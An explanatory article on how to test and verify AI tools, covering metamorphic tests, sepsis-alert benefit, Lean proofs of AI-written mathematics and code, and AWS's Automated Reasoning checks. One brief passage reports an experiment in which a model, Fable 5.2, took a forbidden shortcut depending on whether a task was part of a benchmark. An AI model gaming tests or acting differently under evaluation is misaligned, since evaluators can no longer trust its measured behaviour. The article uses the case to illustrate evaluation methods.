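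A failed test is strong evidence of an error. If two versions of a case have the same right answer and the tool gives different answers, at least one output is wrong, even if nobody knows which. For example, if a hospital changes the names in 1,000 cases and the tool's label changes in 80, at least 80 of the 2,000 outputs, or 4 percent, are wrong.

Passing these tests gives no such limit. As with robustness, a triage tool that labels everyone "can wait" would pass both triage tests, and the tests miss any mistake that affects both versions of a case equally. The contract test is more demanding because the tool has to change its answer to pass. Wiesbrock adds that metamorphic testing produces more test cases but doesn't account for how often each kind occurs, so the violation rate among invented pairs does not measure the error rate among a hospital's patients.

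The professional can also get the rule wrong. For example, "A higher temperature must never lead to a less urgent label" fails for a patient at 34 degrees, who is dangerously cold and would be better off at 37. Age and sex are often relevant in medicine, so a clinician has to decide case by case whether changing them should change the answer. Where it shouldn't, testers can use paired cases to look for the demographic bias that the judges in Rwanda missed. With free-text answers, though, someone still has to decide whether two differently worded replies give the same advice.

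The experiment with Fable 5.2 was in effect a metamorphic test. Whether a task belongs to a benchmark should not affect whether a model takes a forbidden shortcut, but it did, and the tester could see this without knowing the right solution.

### Accuracy and benefit

Accuracy is whether a tool's outputs are right, while benefit is how much the tool improves people's outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. The first Epic model detected 843 cases of sepsis in Michigan. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that all but 183 of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway, so most of the correct alerts had little to add. Those 183 were about one in every 38 patients with an alert.

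The second version did better on timing. When it caught sepsis, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician's first order for antibiotics or related tests, depending on the health system. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths, so it is unknown whether the alerts saved lives. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

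An invented example shows how few alerts may benefit patients. Out of 1,000 patients with sepsis, a model raises an alert for 600. Doctors had not yet suspected sepsis in 300 of the 600, and they act on the alert for 120 of those 300. Earlier treatment saves one in 20 of the 120, or six people. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60 to 70 percent would save one more. Persuading doctors to act on 80 percent of the alerts for unsuspected sepsis, instead of 40 percent, would save six more, though it might also lead them to give more antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

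Accuracy tests cannot supply most of the numbers in that chain, so a hospital needs a trial of the whole decision process when the benefit depends on how people respond to the output. The trial should compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't. Randomising wards or weeks is often better than randomising individual patients, because a nurse who sees alerts for some patients may start looking harder for sepsis in all of them. A program that copies laboratory results from one form to another doesn't need such a trial, because its benefit depends only on whether the copy is correct.

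Trials of this kind are becoming more common. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, notes that randomised evaluations in routine care have begun to show that clinicians make better decisions when they use language models. Better decisions should improve health, but that is much harder to demonstrate. If one sepsis patient in ten dies, a trial would need about 38,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting six fewer deaths per 1,000. The four health systems in the 2026 study together recorded 7,401 sepsis cases. Most hospitals would have to settle for measuring time to treatment and the number of unnecessary prescriptions.

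Testing is easiest to start before the tool goes live. A hospital can run it silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff, which also keeps the alerts from influencing the diagnoses. Wong, Currey and their co-authors would have preferred to test both Epic models this way, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

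## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written mathematics and software

Even a careful trial of an AI tool measures only how often the tool is right, so any particular output may still be wrong. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check each output without verifying the model itself. They require the model to write a formal proof along with the output, and a separate program checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects this to bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He argues that it does little harm here if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

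A proof checker is a small program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has one at its core. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. New proofs in Lean can build on Mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics. Rocq and Isabelle are older proof assistants that work in a similar way.

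### A short proof in Lean

In an invented example, a language model drafts a schedule for paracetamol and has to prove that it never exceeds 4,000 mg a day, the usual maximum for an adult. It writes:

```
theorem daily_limit (dose times : Nat)
    (h1 : dose ≤ 1000) (h2 : times ≤ 4) :
    dose * times ≤ 1000 * 4 :=
  Nat.mul_le_mul h1 h2
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The first line introduces two whole numbers, the size of a dose and the number of doses per day. The second line contains two assumptions, named `h1` and `h2`, and the third contains the conclusion.

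The last line is the proof. `Nat.mul_le_mul` is a theorem in Lean's library: if *p* ≤ *m* and *q* ≤ *n*, then *p* × *q* ≤ *m* × *n*. The checker substitutes `dose` for *p*, 1000 for *m*, `times` for *q* and 4 for *n*. It confirms that `h1` and `h2` are the theorem's two conditions and that the result matches the conclusion in the third line. If the model had written `1000 * 3` there, the result would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

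A proof of a million lines is a longer chain of such steps, and the check does not depend on who found the proof or how. If the model cannot find a proof of a true statement, the statement is falsely rejected, so the recall of this check depends on the model's skill. A false approval of the statement as written would require a bug in the checker, which is unlikely but possible. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a soundness bug in Lean. For important results, people can run several independent checkers on the same proof.

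The limit of 4,000 mg may be too high for a very light patient, and `dose` may count the tablets but not a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. The code doesn't specify milligrams, and the assumption `h2` holds only if nobody gives a fifth dose. Lean accepts the proof in all these cases, so the hospital's pharmacist still has to check the statement, the definitions and the assumptions.

### Reading the statement

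Buzzard gives an example of how easily a statement goes wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A plausible Lean version is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Somebody trying to prove it would find the mistake, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove could go unnoticed.

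To know what a machine-checked proof establishes, a person has to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Only a few of those lines are needed to understand what it proves. But Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when running the checker, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

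Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes an even longer proof, with 17.4 million lines, of a famous problem about prime numbers. It reports that six checkers accepted the proof. According to the article, the proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case because its statement is enormous. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, including 26 exceptional ones. The company Axiom produced a checked proof, but Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would need to understand first. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He writes that the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is a fair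 argument for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, since a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the statement false, but it is much weaker for a new theorem.

The code can also contain assumptions that a reader may miss. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an unproved claim as an axiom. Once the code compiles, a command can list every axiom the theorem relies on, but somebody has to run the command and read the list.

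### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that they cover 372 families of results and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error.

According to Xena, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A checker would have caught this kind of error, because a result with the wrong sign does not match what the next step needs. However, three withdrawals over one error are little evidence of how many mistakes remain in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code.

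A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper's claimed main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. He has no reason to expect problems in the other files, but in mid-November someone still needed to compare the statements in many of them with those in the papers.

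In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to rely on the written argument for that claim.

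Mathematicians who formalize their own papers are in the best position to check the formal statement, because they know what they meant to prove. Taylor gives instructions for formalizing one's own paper with a subscription to a leading AI model. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes formalizing a paper outside his field. He is an expert in Isabelle but calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. Over three weeks, with little more than encouragement from him, Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines that prove the main theorem of a finance paper co-written by his second cousin. Traytel can confirm that Isabelle accepts the proof, but he would need help from someone who knows the finance to judge whether the rather complex formal statement matches the paper.

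### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proofs about software used to take an enormous amount of work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, a 2025 summary of the subject, reports that the proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements of this form:

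for every input smaller than 64 MB: the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. Testing could not establish that these programs never crash, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs alone. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length. Rocq's checker verified the proofs, which are too long for a person to read.

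The two projects proved different things, so the contrast with 20 person-years is not a like-for-like comparison. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that the seL4 proof covers full functional correctness, meaning the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The property in Anthropic's statements is much weaker. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, as long as no assertion checked the picture. Claude did prove a stronger property for some code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published description of its format.

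The proofs also hold only for a model of the computer. Each program runs alone in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a simplified Linux. Most laptops use x86 processors, which run different machine code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a first proof about a complete x86 program and notes that x86 is harder to model. Both projects verify compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the proof.

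Anthropic also published specifications that it could not prove, so the number 123 is not a success rate either. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process. When Claude had to fix a bug before completing a proof, the proof covers the repaired program and not the copies that people had already installed. For those users, the bug reports may be more useful than the proofs.

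### When the model also writes the specification

Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests, so Claude did not have to work out what the programs should do. Developers often have only a description in English, and they may ask a language model to write the formal specification too.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully models turn English requirements into formal specifications. They used 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. They gave each model the requirement and the program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the program was wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

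| Model | Right programs approved (of 500) | Wrong programs approved (of 903) | Precision | Wrong programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 79% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 53% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 47% | 25% |

With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than half of the approved programs were wrong, even though the verifier had proved that each one met its specification. That share would be lower if fewer of the programs tested had been wrong. Even the best model's specifications led to approval for only a quarter of the correct programs.

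Among the 185 false approvals, 74 specifications were too weak to exclude the bug. The other 111 described what the faulty program did instead of what was required. A correct program in the study shows how this can happen. It counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. A wrong formula would have passed in the same way. When the model was also given the requirement, it defined the figure step by step. This specification was closer to the task, but the verifier could not complete the proof.

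These numbers probably understate what is possible now. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode, and newer models have come out since. Their automatic method also left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method found seven.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write specifications for 164 programming tasks. Each specification had to allow hundreds of results known to be right and must not provably allow any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 percent of tasks and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1 percent. But a specification also failed if the model that checked it could not finish the proofs. Even for specifications written by experts, the best model completed the proofs for right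 results on only 30 percent of tasks. The 28 percent is therefore closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of how many specifications were faithful.

One of these tasks is to sort every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others in place. The model's specification for it can be too weak in the same way as the one that let an empty list pass as sorted. If it doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a program can satisfy it by replacing every third element with 0, turning 9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 5, 2 into 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 5, 0. A proof checker will accept a proof that this program meets the specification, even though the program destroys part of the data.

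An impossible assumption is even worse, because any conclusion follows from it. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a translation model had to formalize the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A simple defence is to require an example that satisfies all the assumptions. For the paracetamol theorem, three doses of 500 mg would satisfy them.

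Checking that a specification compiles does not show that it expresses the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5 percent of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification and the model of the system. That seems right, and it weakens Kleppmann's hope that a proof could replace human review of AI-written code. Reviewers can skip the proof, but they still need to read the specification, which may be hard if they don't know the formal language.

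### Which professional outputs can have a proof

Some outputs that doctors and lawyers produce also follow from stated facts by stated rules. These outputs can be proved correct once somebody has translated the rules into formal logic, which is difficult when the rules are written in ordinary language. For other outputs, a proof can cover only part of the question.

| Output | What a proof could establish | What a person still has to judge |
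|---|---|---|
| Medicine schedule | The daily total stays below a set limit | Whether the limit suits this patient |
| Notice to end a contract | The notice date is at least 30 days before the end date | Whether the other party received the notice |
| Benefit payment | The amount follows from the recorded income | Whether the record is right |
| Diagnosis | The recorded findings meet a published list of criteria | Whether the patient has the disease |
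| Forecast of a court's decision | A stated rule gives a certain result for assumed facts | How the judge will see the facts and read the rule |

A patient's records are rarely enough to determine the diagnosis, just as the six triage numbers were not enough to determine whether a patient had sepsis. More tests add evidence but do not make the diagnosis logically certain.

A forecast of a court's decision has a different problem because the judge has not yet decided, and may accept one witness over another or read a word such as "reasonable" more strictly than expected. A lawyer can test a forecasting tool statistically by comparing its past forecasts with the actual judgments.

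A model can still write a formal proof about such a case by assuming the disputed point. For example, it might prove that if a delay of eleven weeks was unreasonable, the buyer may cancel the contract. Lean would accept the proof, but the buyer and seller may disagree only about whether eleven weeks was unreasonable.

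## Checking answers against written rules

Written rules usually determine how much leave an employee gets, whether an airline owes a refund and what a ticket costs, so everyday questions like these are easier to settle than whether a delay was unreasonable. To check a chatbot's answer to such a question by logic, someone must translate both the rules and the answer into a formal language, which normally takes a logician. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, in which language models do both translations and an SMT solver compares the results.

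In December 2024, AWS launched a preview of Automated Reasoning checks, which it promised would "definitively verify compliance" with expert-created policies (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how it performed in tests.

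### Translating the rules

Their running example is an invented park with these admission rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40 percent discount, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent.
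- A 10 percent tax applies to the final expense.

The service splits a document like this into passages. In each passage, a language model picks out the statements that can become rules and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. This is autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal logic by a language model. The low-season rule becomes

`(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`

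The operators come first, so the line means "if it is the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee". The model also writes an English description of each variable. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again.

The service then merges the passages. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so it groups variables with similar descriptions and treats each group as one variable. If it wrongly merged the fee before tax with the fee after tax, every rule about one would also apply to the other. Such mistakes can do a lot of damage and are hard to find in a long policy. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from one 274-page document.

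### Vetting the translation

Someone who knows the policy can then check the translation, although AWS does not require it. An automatic check first flags unused variables and contradictory rules. The user can read the rules in SMT-LIB or as "if … then …" sentences that the service builds from templates. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the statements it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules cover the document.

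Tests are more practical for a domain professional. The user enters a question, an answer and the expected finding, and the service shows whether its own finding matches. If the two differ, either a rule is wrong or the service misread the test.

The solver can also generate scenarios from the rules, which avoids this uncertainty because nothing has to be translated from English. Suppose the model left out the 25 percent cap. The solver might then produce a scenario in which a visitor uses credits and still gets 40 percent off. A ticket clerk would know that this can't happen, so the rules must be wrong. AWS demonstrates this on a mortgage policy in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and advises everyone except experts in logic to start with such scenarios.

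AWS has since automated more of the work. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces that the service can generate test questions and answers from the source document. This saves time, but a model that misinterprets a sentence when writing the rules may repeat the error in the tests. According to *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, customers still told AWS that repeated tuning was the biggest source of friction in building a policy.

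### From an answer to a finding

Suppose a visitor writes that she is a senior, wants to come in the low season and has $35.40. The chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough." Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises and a conclusion:

- Premises (*P*): the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and she has $35.40.
- Conclusion (*C*): she cannot enter.

Translations that look different can mean the same thing, so the solver compares their logic. For each pair of *P* and *C*, it counts how many of the three translations imply "if *P*, then *C*" without making *P* impossible. If all three do, the confidence is 1. If one model had translated the reply as "she can enter", the service would return two competing claims with confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the service requires all three translations to agree.

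The solver then checks the claim against the policy's rules, *M*. As in the verification of a neural network, it adds the opposite of the claim and looks for values that make everything true together. The service returns one of seven findings for each claim:

| Finding | When the service returns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of linked claims |
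| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "They can get in", when "they" is unclear |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "The park has a lovely lake" |
| Impossible | *M* contradicts *P* | "Since credits cover your whole fee, you can get in" |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* contradict *C* | "Low-season admission is $45 before discounts" |
| Valid | *M* and *P* imply *C* | "Low-season admission is $37.50 before discounts" |
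| Satisfiable | *C* could be true or false | "No, $35.40 is not enough" |

The service checks whether the premises are impossible before it labels an answer "Valid", because contradictory premises would prove any conclusion. With a finding of "Impossible", "Invalid" or "Valid", it also lists the rules that led to it. The service only reports results, and the developer's program determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

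A "Valid" finding covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's guide gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve the statement.

### The park ticket

The chatbot's reply looks right if the visitor ignores credits. With 15 credits, the total changes:

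| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | – | $9.00 |
| Rest of the fee, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in with six cents to spare, so "No, it is not enough" does not follow from the rules. It does not contradict them either, since she might not buy credits. The finding is therefore "Satisfiable", and the service returns one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't.

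An and colleagues also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the reply. Both approved it. They assumed that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal, and neither did the calculation. Newer models might well do the calculation.

The finding depends, though, on what the park meant by "final expense", which only the park can confirm. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the whole fee of $38.125, it comes to $3.81 and the total rises to $35.94. On this reading the chatbot was right, because the rules allow her to use at most fifteen credits and using fewer would save less. Having three models translate the answer would not reveal the problem, because all three use the same translated policy.

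### What the 99 percent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) repeats the claim almost word for word, but neither announcement defines accuracy.

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 policy documents. They had 377 right answers, many of which hold only under stated conditions. They created most of the 186 wrong cases from these, by leaving out a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory answers, and added 14 questions that the documents do not answer. Nobody vetted the translated policies. The service judged each of the 563 cases three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

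| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

The service approved 169 of the 1,131 right answers, so its recall was 14.9 percent. Ten of its 179 approvals (5.6 percent) were wrong. It made the right decision in about 42 percent of cases.

The 99 percent comes from a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that were false approvals. Here that is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent. The word is confusing, because a sound verifier makes no false approvals. A check that approves nothing would score 100 percent. The score also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot gave one wrong answer in 100, a check that approved everything would score 99 percent.

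An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. In a regulated business, telling someone that she qualifies for an interest-free loan when she doesn't can be very costly. A refusal is much less serious because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a member of staff. An and colleagues accept that the measure is incomplete without recall, and they report both.

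This is a reasonable way for an operator to count errors. But a customer who sees an approved answer needs to know the precision, which is the share of approved answers that are right. Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 90 percent of its answers were right, and the service approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, only about 1.3 percent of approvals would be wrong. Recall would still be 14.9 percent, so most of the right answers would not be approved and would go to staff or another round of revision.

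None of this supports the advertisement as most buyers would understand it. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, or perhaps the share of right decisions, and both were far below 99 percent. The 99.4 percent score is also less certain than it looks. If the 1,689 decisions were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of false approvals would be 1.0 percent, which only just supports the claim. But the same cases came up three times, so the decisions were not independent.

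### Three translations and other checkers

The ten false approvals probably came from a wrong rule or a wrong translation of the answer, and almost certainly not from the solver. In *address failed automated reasoning tests*, AWS warns that the service can return an incorrect "Valid" if it picks the wrong variables or values. Clear descriptions of the variables help most, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. If a description says only "length of service", for example, one model may enter two years as 2 and another may enter it as 24, counting in months.

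The requirement that three translations agree should catch such slips. An and colleagues tested the service with weaker versions of this requirement and compared it with other methods:

| Check | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| AWS, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
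| AWS, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Language model as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 89.2% | 86.3% |

Requiring three translations to agree reduced false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also eliminated 148 correct approvals. Most of the improvement came from approving less often. If the service had used one translation and discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 would have been false. The extra translations also contribute to a delay of 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

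LINC, an earlier research system that also translates text into logic, made only one false approval, but it gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with several others a model generates for the same question. It approved most of the right answers and about a fifth of the wrong ones.

The least favorable comparison for AWS is with a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that read the policy and reasoned at length before judging. The model approved nearly four times as many right answers as AWS did. About 7.3 percent of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6 percent for AWS, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The model scores 97.1 percent on the soundness measure, below the target of 99. A company could raise that score above 99 percent by sending about three-quarters of the model's approvals, chosen at random, to human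 staff.

The judge cannot give the rules behind its verdict in a form that a separate program can check. Its explanation may be persuasive but wrong, like the two about the park ticket. The list of rules may matter more than the difference in recall to a company that has to show an auditor why it told a customer something.

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that checks a language model's reasoning step by step, translating each step into logic and listing the premises that step needs. In one example, the model argues that Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his father, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The system lists three kinds of premise: the facts in the question, the rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and the common-sense assumption that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A lawyer could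 review that list without reading any logic.

On questions about US tax law, 15.2 percent of the explanations passed, and 87 percent of those led to the right answer, while 80 percent of all answers were right. On biomedical questions, 25.3 percent passed, but only 84.3 percent of those led to the right answer, while 81.4 percent of all answers were right. Biomedical explanations probably depend more on evidence and less on rules than tax explanations do.

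### Exceptions in an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also tested vetting on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They wrote 62 test cases using sentences from the policy, along with questions and answers from a language model and from three people. The correct finding was "Valid" for 44 of the cases.

| | Right answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
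| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 25.0% |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 45.5% |

Vetting took several hours of human work. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the tests, because the people who did the vetting had already seen about two thirds of the tests. Twenty approvals without an error are also compatible with an error rate of up to 14 percent. Still, recall nearly doubled, and probably no one could have resolved the policy's ambiguities without asking the airline. For example, passengers may be able to get a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight.

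Exceptions caused another problem. Near the beginning, the policy states that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model translated these passages into two rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied boarding, there is a refund.

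A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated is due a refund under one rule but not the other. The solver therefore treats her situation as impossible, so the service returned "Impossible" for a correct answer. The fix is to add "unless the airline denied boarding" to the general rule and do the same for every other exception.

Statutes also put a general rule in one section and exceptions in others. Catala, a programming language for law, has a built-in way to handle this. *Catala* (2021) explains that the language uses prioritized default logic, in which a general rule applies unless a higher-priority exception does. A programmer could enter both airline rules as they stand and mark the second as an exception. If the airline later added another exception, the programmer wouldn't have to rewrite the general rule.

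People write Catala code by hand, following the text of the law. They have used it for complex sections of the US tax code and for calculating French family benefits, and its developers have tested it in user studies. A program called a compiler translates the code into a simpler language, which can then be translated into ordinary programming languages. The developers proved that the first translation preserves the code's meaning. The proof does not establish that the code matches the statute, so a lawyer still has to compare the two.

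The two methods suit different tasks. A Catala program calculates the amount due from the facts of a case, so it can supply a reference answer for an AI system that calculates the same benefit. The AWS service checks sentences, and it needs a translation of every answer. Writing code by hand is worth the effort for a tax law that applies to millions of people and changes through a formal process, but it would be a lot of work for a park's admission rules.

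### Letting the chatbot try again

An and colleagues propose that a chatbot use the findings to correct its own answers. They collected policies from six businesses, had people vet the translations, and had a language model revise each answer the service rejected. After three rounds, the share of "Valid" answers rose from 9 to 46 percent.

The two scenarios that come with a "Satisfiable" finding helped most, because they show which condition the answer left out. The chatbot at the park could change its reply to "If you don't use credits, $35.40 is not enough", which follows from the rules. Within five rounds, revision succeeded for 69 percent of the "Satisfiable" answers and 83 percent of the "Invalid" ones, but for only 25 percent of those with ambiguous translations and none of the "Impossible" ones. In the last two groups, the problem is often in the translated policy, which rewording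 the answer does not fix.

The 46 percent is the service's own assessment, so it does not show how many of the revised answers were right. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. If the checks are independent and the service approves 1.8 percent of wrong answers each time, as in the main test, an answer that stays wrong through three revisions has about a 7 percent chance of passing at least one of the four checks.

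The main test included 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents. After up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to only one of them, which is reassuring, though 14 questions is a small sample. Three language-model checkers used in the same way approved answers to all 14.

The revised reply about credits is true, but the visitor would rather have learned that she can get in by spending $9 on credits. An answer can receive the finding "Valid" even if it is unhelpful.

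### Reports that only partly follow rules

A professional report consists mostly of free text, unlike a price or a refund, which depends on a few facts. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert write damage reports on medical devices for insurers and courts. Because the expert is bound by confidentiality, a small language model writes the drafts on a local computer.

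HAIMEDA applies logical rules before the model writes anything. To draft a description of damage, for example, the model needs one of two sets of facts: the device's type, serial number and category, or the category, a description of the damage and the party involved. If both sets are incomplete, the model doesn't start. After the model writes a chapter, other checks compare it with the expert's notes. A program can match dates and serial numbers exactly, even when their formats differ, as with 2024-11-03 in the notes and 03.11.2024 in the draft. For whole statements, the system measures how similar the draft's wording and meaning are to the notes.

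Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check 100 times, on text in which they had planted false details or removed true ones:

| What the check covers | Method | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity to the notes | 72% | 65% |

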